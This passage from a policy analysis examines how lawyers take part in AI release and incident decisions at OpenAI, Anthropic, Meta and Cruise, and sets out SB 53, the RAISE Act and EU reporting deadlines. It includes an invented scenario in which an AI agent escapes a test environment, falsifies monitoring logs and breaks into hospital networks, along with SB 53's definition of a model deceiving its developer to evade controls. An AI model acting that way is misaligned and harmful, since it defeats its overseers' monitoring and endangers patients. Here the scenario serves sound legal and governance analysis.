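The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Where OpenAI's lawyers do appear

OpenAI names its lawyers in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the older policy as the foundation and the framework as an application of it to specific legal obligations.

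The general counsel is one of several officers who may propose changes to this second framework. The legal department oversees the process and determines which changes are needed. Material changes go to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, and OpenAI publishes them with its reasons within 30 days. The company also promises ongoing legal and compliance reviews of whether staff follow the framework.

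The lawyers therefore help to write and maintain the rules, but OpenAI gives them no stated part in applying the rules to a particular model. For those decisions, it refers readers to the appendix of the older policy, under which the chief executive decides. Maintaining the rules could still matter a good deal. When the chief executive in the invented example proposed requiring only half an evaluation, a legal department in charge of changes to the rules could at least have insisted on a written justification, though OpenAI doesn't say that its legal department could refuse such a change.

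The second framework also covers smaller disasters. It applies to risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage or losses, in a single incident. The limit in the older policy is thousands of deaths or serious injuries.

For incidents, OpenAI has a separate response plan under which staff assess how serious the incident is, investigate it, contain the damage, and work out whether any law or voluntary commitment calls for a report. A lawyer presumably helps with that last step, although OpenAI doesn't say so. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is responsible for complying with the European code, and its board oversees the risks there, so a lawyer at the American parent would have to be clear about which of the two companies she was advising.

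### Anthropic: the Responsible Scaling Officer and the Trust

Anthropic's equivalent policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, has changed more. The 2025 version set out a fairly simple path to release. Staff tested a model against a list of capability thresholds and wrote a report. If the model had crossed a threshold, they wrote a second report on whether the required safeguards were in place. The chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the company could go ahead. They shared the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can elect directors and whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic.

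Some of the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties in that version resembled a lawyer's. The officer interpreted the policy, checked major contracts against it, received staff reports of possible violations, and told the board about serious ones. In 2024, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who trained as a physicist. He probably understands the tests better than any general counsel would, but he has no law licence to lose and no professional duty to take concerns past the chief executive to the board. Any duty he has to escalate comes from a policy that the company can change.

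Anthropic has previously changed its rules after missing a deadline. Its policy page lists the ways it fell short during the policy's first year, including one set of evaluations that finished three days after the three-month limit (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic says the delay gave it better evaluations, and it extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed work. The change may well have been sensible, but the invented chief executive wanted to do roughly the same thing at four o'clock, and an outsider would find it hard to tell the two cases apart.

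Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July. It relies on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic explains whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and on published safety goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". A separate list of recommendations describes what the whole industry would need to do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic can still pause if it chooses.

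If the policy commits the company to not releasing a model until it has certain safeguards, a lawyer can cite that commitment when she objects to a release. She has much less to cite if the policy only sets the safeguards as a goal. She could still object if the company misreported its progress towards the goal, because that might deceive customers or investors.

In return, the new policy gives more of a role to people who don't run the company. If Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because its model would add little to existing risks, the board and the Trust must approve, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. This would apply if an executive argued that the model could do little extra harm because a competitor was about to launch a similar one. OpenAI instead requires a public acknowledgement when it lowers its safeguards for that kind of reason. Since version 3.2 of Anthropic's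 policy, the Trust can also ask for an external review of a Risk Report, approve the reviewers, and expect regular briefings.

Both companies also treat their own staff's use of a model as a separate stage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on review before internal deployment, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* distinguishes between safeguards for research, internal use and public release. A general counsel who joins the decision-making only for the public launch may be too late, because agents can cause harm while a model is still being tested.

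Anthropic keeps its legal compliance documents, including those for California's law, separate from the policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode has criticised this, complaining that the compliance framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on internal deployments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, including supporting the California law. His reply answers the suggestion that Anthropic doesn't care about safety, but doesn't explain which of the two documents a lawyer can enforce.

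### Six companies compared

The table uses the 2025 texts of four other frameworks: Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*. Companies revise these documents often, and California has since required the largest developers to publish one.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Lawyers named |
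|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025 and 2026) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | Board | Only for changes to the legal framework and compliance reviews |
| Anthropic (2025 roles, 2026 approvals) | Staff who write the reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust must approve if the case rests partly on marginal risk | Not among the 2025 decision-makers |
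| Google DeepMind (2025) | Staff who prepare the safety case | Corporate governance bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council | Not stated | No |
| Meta (2025) | Experts from several disciplines | A leadership team | Not stated | Yes, as one discipline the experts could come from |
| Microsoft (2025) | Staff who assess the model | Executives responsible for AI governance, or delegates | Board oversees, with no stated power to reverse | No |
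| xAI (2025) | "Risk owners" for particular risks | Not stated | Not stated | No |

The last column is weak evidence about who takes part in these decisions. Microsoft's framework requires the Chief Responsible AI Officer to review changes to the company's practices. Natasha Crampton, who held that post when Microsoft published the framework, is a lawyer and had been lead counsel to the company's advisory committee on responsible AI, but the job title doesn't indicate a legal background. A policy can also mention lawyers while requiring little involvement from them. Meta's mention of legal experts would be satisfied if one lawyer read a summary, and nobody would have to follow that lawyer's advice. Testimony and leaked documents are better evidence of whether the companies follow these procedures.

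### When a policy becomes a legal duty

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. If a company breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

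This gives the general counsel at the Wednesday launch a stronger argument. If the company's SB 53 framework includes the promise to finish outside testing, launching with the testing half done could break the law. If the promise is instead in a voluntary policy on another web page, she has to rely on the more general law against deceiving customers. The lawyers who decide which promises go in which document may therefore constrain a release, or free it from constraint, months before anyone proposes it.

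The chief executive can still change the framework. SB 53 gives the company 30 days to publish a material change and its justification, so he could change the rule on Monday, launch on Wednesday, and publish the justification in March. But by Wednesday the company must also publish a report on the model that covers its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part. The lawyer can insist that this report is accurate, and the company would find it awkward to write "half" in a report published for the launch.

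The law also lets staff bypass an unhelpful executive. Large developers must have an anonymous channel through which staff who work on these risks can report dangers or violations, and must tell officers and directors about the reports at least every quarter. Quarterly reporting is too slow for an urgent decision, but it could alert the board to a pattern of ignored warnings.

### Deadlines after an incident

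New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice gives its signatories specific deadlines, in days, for these reports. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the code. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the deadlines, and Meta declined to sign.

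| Source of the duty | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53, urgent cases | Discovering that such an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police | $1 million per violation |
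| RAISE Act | Determining that an incident occurred | 72 hours | New York's AI office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and code | Learning that the model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

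For a company with worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum European penalty would be €600 million. The American fines are small for such a company, although a report that turns out to be false could cost it much more in later lawsuits.

Under the European code, a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days to report a death, and fifteen days to report serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A company may need longer to report a death than a cybersecurity breach because it has to find out whether its model contributed to the death.

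SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

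The fourth doesn't require anyone to have been hurt, but it excludes deception during a test designed to bring it out.

### One incident and five deadlines

At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February 2027, an engineer at the invented company discovers that an agent running its model escaped from a test environment overnight. The agent falsified the logs that the monitoring software reads, then got into the network of a hospital group with sites in California and Belgium. The company is big enough for all of these laws to apply and has signed the European code.

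At two in the afternoon, the Californian hospitals start turning ambulances away. Nobody has been hurt, so the kinds of incident that require an injury don't yet apply. The falsified logs may fit the fourth kind. The general counsel knows the definition, but only the research staff know whether they designed the test to provoke deception. The hidden-profile experiments suggest that groups are bad at combining facts that different members hold.

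If it is a critical safety incident, the company has until two o'clock on Tuesday to tell an appropriate authority about the danger to patients. A sensible lawyer would probably not wait for the group to agree on whether it meets the definition. An unnecessary call to the police would do little harm, but a day's delay could leave the hospitals trying to repair a network without having been told that an agent is still inside it.

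At five o'clock on Monday, the decision group concludes that this is a critical safety incident. New York's 72-hour deadline is therefore five o'clock on Thursday. If the group had put off its meeting until Wednesday afternoon, the company could have claimed that it had until Saturday. The law's wording gives executives a reason to delay a conclusion, and a lawyer who cares mainly about the deadline may be tempted to help them. A regulator would ask when the company had enough facts to decide.

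In Europe, the reporting deadlines run from Monday morning, when the engineer traced the break-in to the model. If the disruption to the Belgian hospitals is serious and irreversible, the company's first report is due on Wednesday 3 February. If the hospitals can restore their systems, the company may treat the incident as a serious cybersecurity breach and report by Saturday 6 February. It is hard to know by Wednesday whether the disruption will be irreversible, so reporting by then is safer.

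California's ordinary deadline comes last, on Tuesday 16 February, but the company may still have to report in Europe after that. If it sends its first European report on 3 February and has not resolved the incident, it must send an update by 3 March. If it resolves the incident on 10 March, the final report is due by 9 May, 60 days later.

The deadlines are only part of the lawyer's work. Suppose the company tells the AI Office on Wednesday that no patients came to harm, and on Thursday morning a hospital reports that one did. The New York report must now include the harm, and somebody has to correct the European one. If the engineer had first noticed the escape on Sunday night and told only his manager, a regulator might also argue that the company discovered it then, and that several reporting periods began before the general counsel knew. A lawyer who already works with the incident team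 is more likely to hear about the escape on Sunday.

### What boards and auditors are supposed to do

Signatories to the European code should also decide who is responsible for these risks. They should give oversight to a board committee or a suitable independent body, make particular executives responsible for managing the risks, and have other people support, monitor and check that work. The code suggests a chief risk officer and a head of internal audit for some of these jobs, but doesn't reserve one for a lawyer. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a template for companies writing a framework under the code, with headings for defining responsibilities, providing resources and promoting a healthy risk culture.

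President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), and calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A general counsel could take an objection to that committee, but only if she can reach it without going through the chief executive.

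Nobody can enforce the accord directly, but a company that advertises its participation and then ignores the terms could be deceiving its customers. Its lawyers therefore have a reason to check that the auditor exists and has access to the facts.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from within the company. The arrangements include rules on disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. Lawyers probably drafted many of these rules, and drafting them can matter as much as attending the release meeting. For example, unfinished tests are more likely to come up before a launch if the rules let assessors speak freely to the head of security.

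Anthropic has filed a registration statement with the SEC to sell shares to the public, as thezvi notes. Lawyers who advise it on that filing now come under Part 205, which requires them to report internally any evidence of material violations.

### Who lawyers report to in ordinary companies

No published survey covers general counsel at frontier AI developers, of whom there are only a handful. The nearest evidence is a yearly survey of chief legal officers at companies in general, run by the Association of Corporate Counsel, a professional body for in-house lawyers. In the early 2020s, between several hundred and about a thousand officers took part each year, and roughly four in five reported to the chief executive.

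A lawyer who reports to the chief executive can more easily join the meetings where executives make decisions, while one who reports to the finance chief may not hear about a release until it needs a contract. But reporting to the chief executive also means that the person she may have to oppose sets her pay. The surveys can't show which effect is larger because they don't compare decisions at companies with different reporting lines.

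Responsibility for AI is less settled. The International Association of Privacy Professionals surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories for its *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*. About 77 per cent said their organisations were working on AI governance, but in most of them no single department had primary responsibility for it. Legal and compliance departments shared the work with privacy, technology and data teams.

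The respondents were volunteers, many from the privacy profession, and probably more interested in governance than most. Most of their employers buy or use AI systems but do not train the most powerful ones. A lawyer in such a company may spend her time on whether staff can put customer records into a chatbot, so we can infer little from her being "responsible for AI" about whether she could stop a launch.

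## Release decisions at AI companies: testimony and leaked documents

The most detailed public account of a lawyer's part in a release decision comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, its co-founder Greg Brockman and Microsoft. Musk claimed that they had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose. At the trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026, a former executive testified about a 2023 disagreement over whether a model needed a safety review, and about what the company's lawyers had said on the matter.

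### The GPT-4 Turbo dispute

In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft jointly ran a deployment safety board that reviewed models before release. It was separate from the Safety Advisory Group that now advises OpenAI's chief executive. In a video deposition played on 6 May 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Sam Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go to the deployment safety board. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she answered "No" when a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth.

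Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI in 2021 as general counsel. She described a "misalignment" between the two men's accounts and said she then made sure the model went to the safety board to be safe.

Peters does not name the model. Keach Hagey, who investigated Altman's 2023 dismissal for the *Wall Street Journal*, identified it as GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and more capable version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced that November. Windows Central's summary of her article describes a screenshot, apparently from Murati's Slack messages, of Altman's claim about the lawyers. The *New Yorker* later reported that when Murati asked Kwon about the claim, he replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression", according to Gizmodo's *Anonymous Sources Detail Sam Altman’s Alleged Untrustworthiness in New Report*.

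Altman rejects the accusation of dishonesty. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, listed several witnesses, including Murati, who had testified that Altman lied to or misled people. Altman replied that he was not aware of their testimony but disagreed with it (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). He described himself as an "honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Altman's lawyers later filed a brief objecting to Molo's questions, according to Tech Brew's *Altman’s day in court*.

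None of these answers explains why Altman thought the lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo, if he did think so. Kwon, now OpenAI's chief strategy officer, does not appear to have given his account in public. The jury did not need to decide who was right, because Musk's claims were about OpenAI's charitable purpose.

### One witness behind several accounts

The testimony, the memo to OpenAI's board and the press reports all depend heavily on Murati, so they are not fully independent evidence. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, included the episode in a 52-page memo that he sent to the independent directors before they fired Altman in November 2023. OpenAI's lawyer questioned him about it in October 2025. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he says that all the screenshots in that section came from Murati.

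Sutskever had accused Altman of misreporting the opinion of Kwon, a lawyer, without asking Kwon what his opinion was. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said, adding that secondhand knowledge should prompt further investigation.

Sutskever also sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared it might leak. A lawyer working with the directors could have asked whom he had spoken to, suggested a call to Kwon, and kept a copy of the memo. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed and attributed this to the board's inexperience.

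Murati's testimony should be taken seriously because she gave it under threat of perjury, as Futurism notes, and messages from the time seem to support it. She also criticised the board's decision to fire Altman, so she was not simply defending it. But she now runs a competing AI company, as does Musk, whose lawyers used her testimony to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The headline material of *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) says her records "mostly confuse her own story".

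Altman and Kwon probably gave Murati different accounts of the legal position, but it is less certain that Altman lied. He could have misunderstood a qualified answer or asked Kwon a slightly different question. For example, Kwon might have said that GPT-4 Turbo could skip the review if it was no more capable than GPT-4. If Altman repeated the conclusion without the condition, Kwon could honestly have been confused about where Altman got it.

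### How the advice got lost

Nobody seems to have published what Kwon advised. Murati's reported testimony shows that Kwon disagreed with Altman's account, but not whether Kwon thought the rules required a review. Legal privilege may be the reason his advice is unpublished, since OpenAI could have tried to use it to keep the advice confidential.

It was reasonable to ask a lawyer whether GPT-4 Turbo had to go to the board, because when a company improves a model it has already reviewed, someone has to decide whether its rules require another review. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, thinks Altman's conduct justified his dismissal, but says that skipping the board "was not crazy". He objects to misrepresenting the lawyers' opinion.

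The weakness was that Murati heard the legal advice from Altman, the chief executive, apparently with no written version to check it against. A claim that "legal says we don't need a review" carries the authority of both the chief executive and the lawyers, even if the lawyers never said it. Murati was senior enough to ask the general counsel directly, but a more junior engineer might have taken Altman's word for it.

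If Kwon had been an embedded adviser and present for the conversation, he could have corrected Altman immediately, provided he was willing to contradict his boss in front of colleagues. A sign-off rule would have required Kwon's approval in his own words. But he could also have sent everyone relying on his advice a short note stating the question, the facts he was assuming and his answer. That would have been enough whether Altman was mistaken or dishonest.

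The note should also state the capacity in which its author is writing. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether he was sure Kwon had been general counsel at the time, Sutskever could not remember Kwon's title. Ratnam (2026), in *Sam Altman vs Elon Musk*, reports that Kwon did hold the post. But when a general counsel moves to a strategy job, as Kwon eventually did, colleagues may keep treating his opinions as the legal department's.

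Murati's decision to send the model to the board was sensible even without a clear answer on whether it needed review, because an unnecessary review would have taken some time but skipping a necessary one could have let a serious defect through. The accounts of her testimony omit what the board found and whether it changed the release. Murati enforced a procedure, possibly with Kwon's help, but there is no evidence that either of them made the model safer.

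### The GPT-4 test in India

The joint safety board had been bypassed before. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with users of its Bing search engine in India before the board had approved the test. OpenAI's directors found out too late to stop it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* for *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* (2024). Microsoft initially denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Microsoft said that some had used an early version of GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand but had approved them later. This is stronger evidence than the GPT-4 Turbo testimony because Microsoft confirmed the main part of the claim despite having an interest in denying it.

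OpenAI's directors learned of Microsoft's test by chance. Hagey reports that an employee stopped one of them in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting and asked about it. Accounts of Altman's responsibility differ slightly. Thezvi writes that Altman allowed Microsoft to run the test without approval, while *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* says that Microsoft ran it and Altman failed to tell the board.

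If OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft required Microsoft to get approval for the test, Kwon, as OpenAI's general counsel, could have complained that Microsoft had broken the agreement. If OpenAI was responsible for getting approval, he would have had to ask his own chief executive why the company hadn't. Published accounts of the test do not seem to mention lawyers at either company, so the lawyers may have given bad advice, given good advice that nobody followed, or never heard about the test.

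Approving a test afterwards is also a poor substitute for reviewing it first. Thezvi argues that records of the chatbot's conversations entered the data used to train later AI models and may have affected them permanently. The size of any effect is uncertain, but a safety board cannot reverse it by approving the test a few months later.

That same winter, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

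Toner and Murati each discovered a problem by checking a claim with its supposed source. Neither needed a law degree to do this, although a lawyer might do it more routinely because lawyers learn to distrust hearsay. Toner could ask for records because the safety board was supposed to document its approvals, but Murati had to rely on Kwon being available and willing to answer.

After Altman's return, a committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his dismissal. In a summary published in March 2024, OpenAI said that the old board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety. Ortutay and O'Brien report that Toner testified about Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight. Both motives could have played a part, since directors who doubt what a chief executive says about safety reviews will probably trust him less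 in general.

### Meta's chatbot standards

The dispute at OpenAI was over what a lawyer had said. At Meta, a leaked document recorded the legal department's approval of a bad rule.

In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters published *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, offer false medical info*. He had obtained an internal document of more than 200 pages that told Meta's staff and contractors what its chatbots were allowed to say. The rules allowed a chatbot to have romantic or sensual conversations with a child, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the standards.

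Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that such conversations with children should never have been allowed and that the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". Meta removed the examples after Reuters asked about them. Stone also admitted that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently.

Calling the examples erroneous does not explain why several departments approved them. The lawyers may have read the passage about children and concluded that no law prohibited it. Or they may have approved the document without reading every page, or objected and been overruled. The Reuters report does not show which of these happened or how senior the lawyers were.

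Some other rules in the document resemble legal advice. The standards barred chatbots from giving definitive medical, legal or financial advice with phrases such as "I recommend". They allowed a chatbot to write a false article saying that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection, provided it added that the claim was untrue. Rules like these may help a company defend itself against a lawsuit, but it's much less clear that they protect the child or the person in the article.

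This would fit the concern that legal liability can become the prominent value in a decision. But the document does not identify who wrote each rule, and engineers or policy staff could have proposed the disclaimers.

The approval worked badly even as a way of reducing legal risk. Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation of Meta the day after Reuters published its report. Someone in the legal department could have asked how a rule allowing romantic conversations with children would look to a parent or a senator, whether or not it was lawful. A lawyer who was present when the rule was first proposed is more likely to ask that than one who reviews 200 pages at the end of the process.

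### Meta's lawyers and research on teenagers

A court ruling in the District of Columbia raises a different concern, that lawyers may influence which facts reach the executives. The District sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it had misled the public about how safe its platforms were for young people. The District wanted to use internal messages in which Meta's lawyers advised its researchers, but Meta said the messages were privileged.

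Under the crime-fraud exception, attorney-client privilege does not protect communications that the client used to further a crime or fraud. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the District of Columbia Superior Court applied the exception to some of Meta's messages. She found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or change findings about harm to teenagers in order to limit the company's liability.

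Meta disagreed with the ruling. It said the messages were routine and appropriate discussions between lawyers and their client, and that nobody had deleted or destroyed any research findings.

The ruling was about whether the District could use the messages, and a court can apply the exception without deciding that the company committed fraud. One trial judge's ruling also does not bind judges elsewhere, who might interpret similar messages differently. The ruling is still stronger evidence than an anonymous leak, because the judge heard arguments from both sides.

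Former employees have made similar claims about other research at Meta. Jason Sattizahn, who studied the safety of its virtual-reality products, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the company's lawyers had restricted research on harm to children. Meta replied that the allegations relied on a few selected examples and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022.

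Both positions could be accurate, because a company can approve 180 studies and still have lawyers weaken the few that worry them most. Checking whether this happened would require comparing the researchers' drafts with the final versions and counting how often lawyers corrected real errors and how often they removed uncomfortable findings.

The same could happen before an AI release. Suppose the invented company's head of security writes that the model "will help criminals break into hospitals", and the general counsel asks him to write that it "may have implications for network security". Her change improves the report if the tests support only the vaguer claim, but if they support his original sentence, it makes the report less useful to the executives who have to decide on Wednesday. She could avoid this problem by leaving his findings alone and adding her legal advice in a separate note.

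Meta's research on teenagers was about social media, so it is only an indirect guide to what AI companies do when they release models.

### Delays, pauses and what the public cannot see

Public accounts of the many delays in 2026 appear to contain almost nothing about what in-house lawyers advised. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to continue OpenAI's pause on its models until independent oversight existed. Such a pause raises many legal questions, including what the company has promised its customers and what it must tell regulators. OpenAI probably consulted its lawyers, but it isn't clear whether they recommended the pause, opposed it or only helped to announce it.

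Employees who might supply missing details have reasons to keep quiet. The same month, OpenAI defended its dismissal of several safety researchers, alleging a "breach of trust". The researchers said that firing them would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). If they are right, executives will hear fewer warnings and the public will learn less about how executives respond to them.

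Leaks and lawsuits also tend to reveal failures. If a general counsel persuades her colleagues to limit a release and nothing goes wrong, nobody has much reason to sue or call a journalist, and the company will probably keep her advice confidential. The public is more likely to hear about a lawyer whom the executives misquoted or ignored.

The cases at OpenAI and Meta can show how legal advice goes wrong but not how often, because failures may be more likely than improvements to become public. Suppose, for illustration, that lawyers improve 40 releases and fail badly in 4. If each failure has a 50 per cent chance of becoming public and each improvement a 1 per cent chance, the public would on average hear of two failures (4 × 0.5) and 0.4 improvements (40 × 0.01). Most of the known cases would be failures, even though lawyers had helped ten times as often as they had failed.

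Improvements are easier to see when a regulator is involved. Google postponed the European launch of its Bard chatbot in June 2023, after Ireland's data protection regulator said the company had not provided enough information about privacy. Google launched Bard there the following month, with more information for users and more control over their data, and agreed to report to the regulator after three months. The law delayed the release by a few weeks and apparently improved it. Google's own lawyers may have recommended those changes from the beginning or argued that they were unnecessary.

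## AI incidents: who decided, who was told and when

Lawyers' conduct is easier to trace after an incident than before a release, because regulators ask who knew what and when. In the best-documented case, a self-driving car from Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in October 2023. Cruise's lawyers took part in much of what followed.

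On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars. The next day, the company hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what its staff had told officials. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise filed the resulting report with the state's Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators, so its report is better evidence of what employees wrote to one another than of what officials saw and heard.

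### What Cruise's lawyers knew

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a human driver hit a woman at a crossing, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise later explained that the car tried to pull over because its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Early news reports blamed the Cruise car for the accident and left out the other driver.

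Overnight, the executives focused mainly on correcting those news reports. More than 200 employees passed through an online "war room", where an engineer, Matt Wood, wrote at 3:45 a.m. that the car seemed to have moved with the woman underneath it. Staff discussed this at a 6 a.m. meeting of over 100 people, including some of the legal team. The senior leaders discussed it at 6:45 and decided not to change the company's public statement. Until the afternoon, press officers kept telling journalists that the car had stopped immediately after hitting her.

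Alicia Fenrick, a deputy general counsel, understood the problem by the time she prepared for a call with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. A colleague's notes suggest she considered the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly" and thought Cruise would have to explain it. But the team planned to play the full 45-second video and wait for questions, because they thought the video needed no explanation.

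Wood played the video over a poor home internet connection. Andrew Rubenstein, another Cruise lawyer on the call, told a colleague afterwards that the call had gone "as well as it could", but that the video had cut out before the car started moving again. He expected questions once NHTSA had the full video, which Cruise sent at 1:40 p.m.

Half an hour after the NHTSA call, Jeff Bleich, Cruise's chief legal officer, met the DMV's director in Cruise's offices, with others joining online. By his own account, Bleich did not yet know about the dragging. He watched the officials' reactions instead of the video, and learned of it at around noon. Fenrick, who had joined so that the two meetings would have some attendees in common, did know, but nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

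Earlier that morning, Bleich had agreed to a plan to show the DMV a four-second clip of the human driver's car hitting the woman, followed by the full video. Cruise does not seem to have used the clip. If Bleich's account is right, his colleagues consulted him about how to present the accident before he knew the most important fact about it.

| Meeting or call on 3 October | Lawyers known to have taken part | What officials saw | What Cruise said about the dragging |
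|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | Fenrick, Rubenstein | A video that cut out before the second movement | Nothing |
| DMV, 11:30 a.m. | Bleich, Fenrick | Disputed | Nothing |
| Public Utilities Commission, about 12:30 p.m. | None | No video (Cruise's employee says he offered one, and the official denies it) | Nothing |
| City transport, police and fire officials, 3:30 p.m. | None | The full video, several times | Confirmed it when asked |

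The DMV says the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Several Cruise participants remembered playing the full version, but one agreed with the DMV. A forensic examination of Wood's computer was inconclusive.

The city officials were the only officials who discussed the dragging with Cruise that day, and they met no lawyers. This is weak evidence that the lawyers made things worse, because the city officials had a working video and asked about what they saw. Cruise's staff had planned to wait for questions at that meeting too.

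At midday, engineers showed the crisis team and the senior leaders a chart of the car's movements. A deputy counsel responsible for regulation and compliance attended, but nobody then contacted NHTSA or the DMV to make sure the agencies understood what had happened. The executives closed the war room that evening. Some employees suggested to Bleich and others that a smaller team keep meeting. He liked the idea, but nobody set one up.

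More than 100 people had the important fact, so this was not a hidden profile, but nobody was responsible for checking whether each regulator had it too. Quinn Emanuel wrote that there was "no captain of the ship", and thought senior lawyers and government affairs staff should have led the briefings instead of relying on an engineer.

### A sign-off that corrected the wording

NHTSA also required a written report within a day, describing what happened before, during and after the crash. A paralegal drafted it, and Cruise's policy required Fenrick and the communications director to approve it. The paralegal said he did not know that the car had dragged the pedestrian. During the review, Cruise changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian" and deleted a line saying that the car was undamaged. Nobody discussed adding the dragging to the report.

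Cruise filed the report at 2:37 p.m., about an hour after sending NHTSA the full video. Bleich had by then known about the dragging for about two and a half hours, according to his own account, but nobody was required to show him the report.

The company had a sign-off rule and a lawyer who knew the missing fact, but the report still went out without it. One reason may be that the lawyers misunderstood what NHTSA wanted. Rubenstein later wrote in a draft explanation that the report's purpose was to notify the agency of a crash, and Fenrick approved the draft. That explanation is hard to reconcile with NHTSA's rule, which requires "post-crash details".

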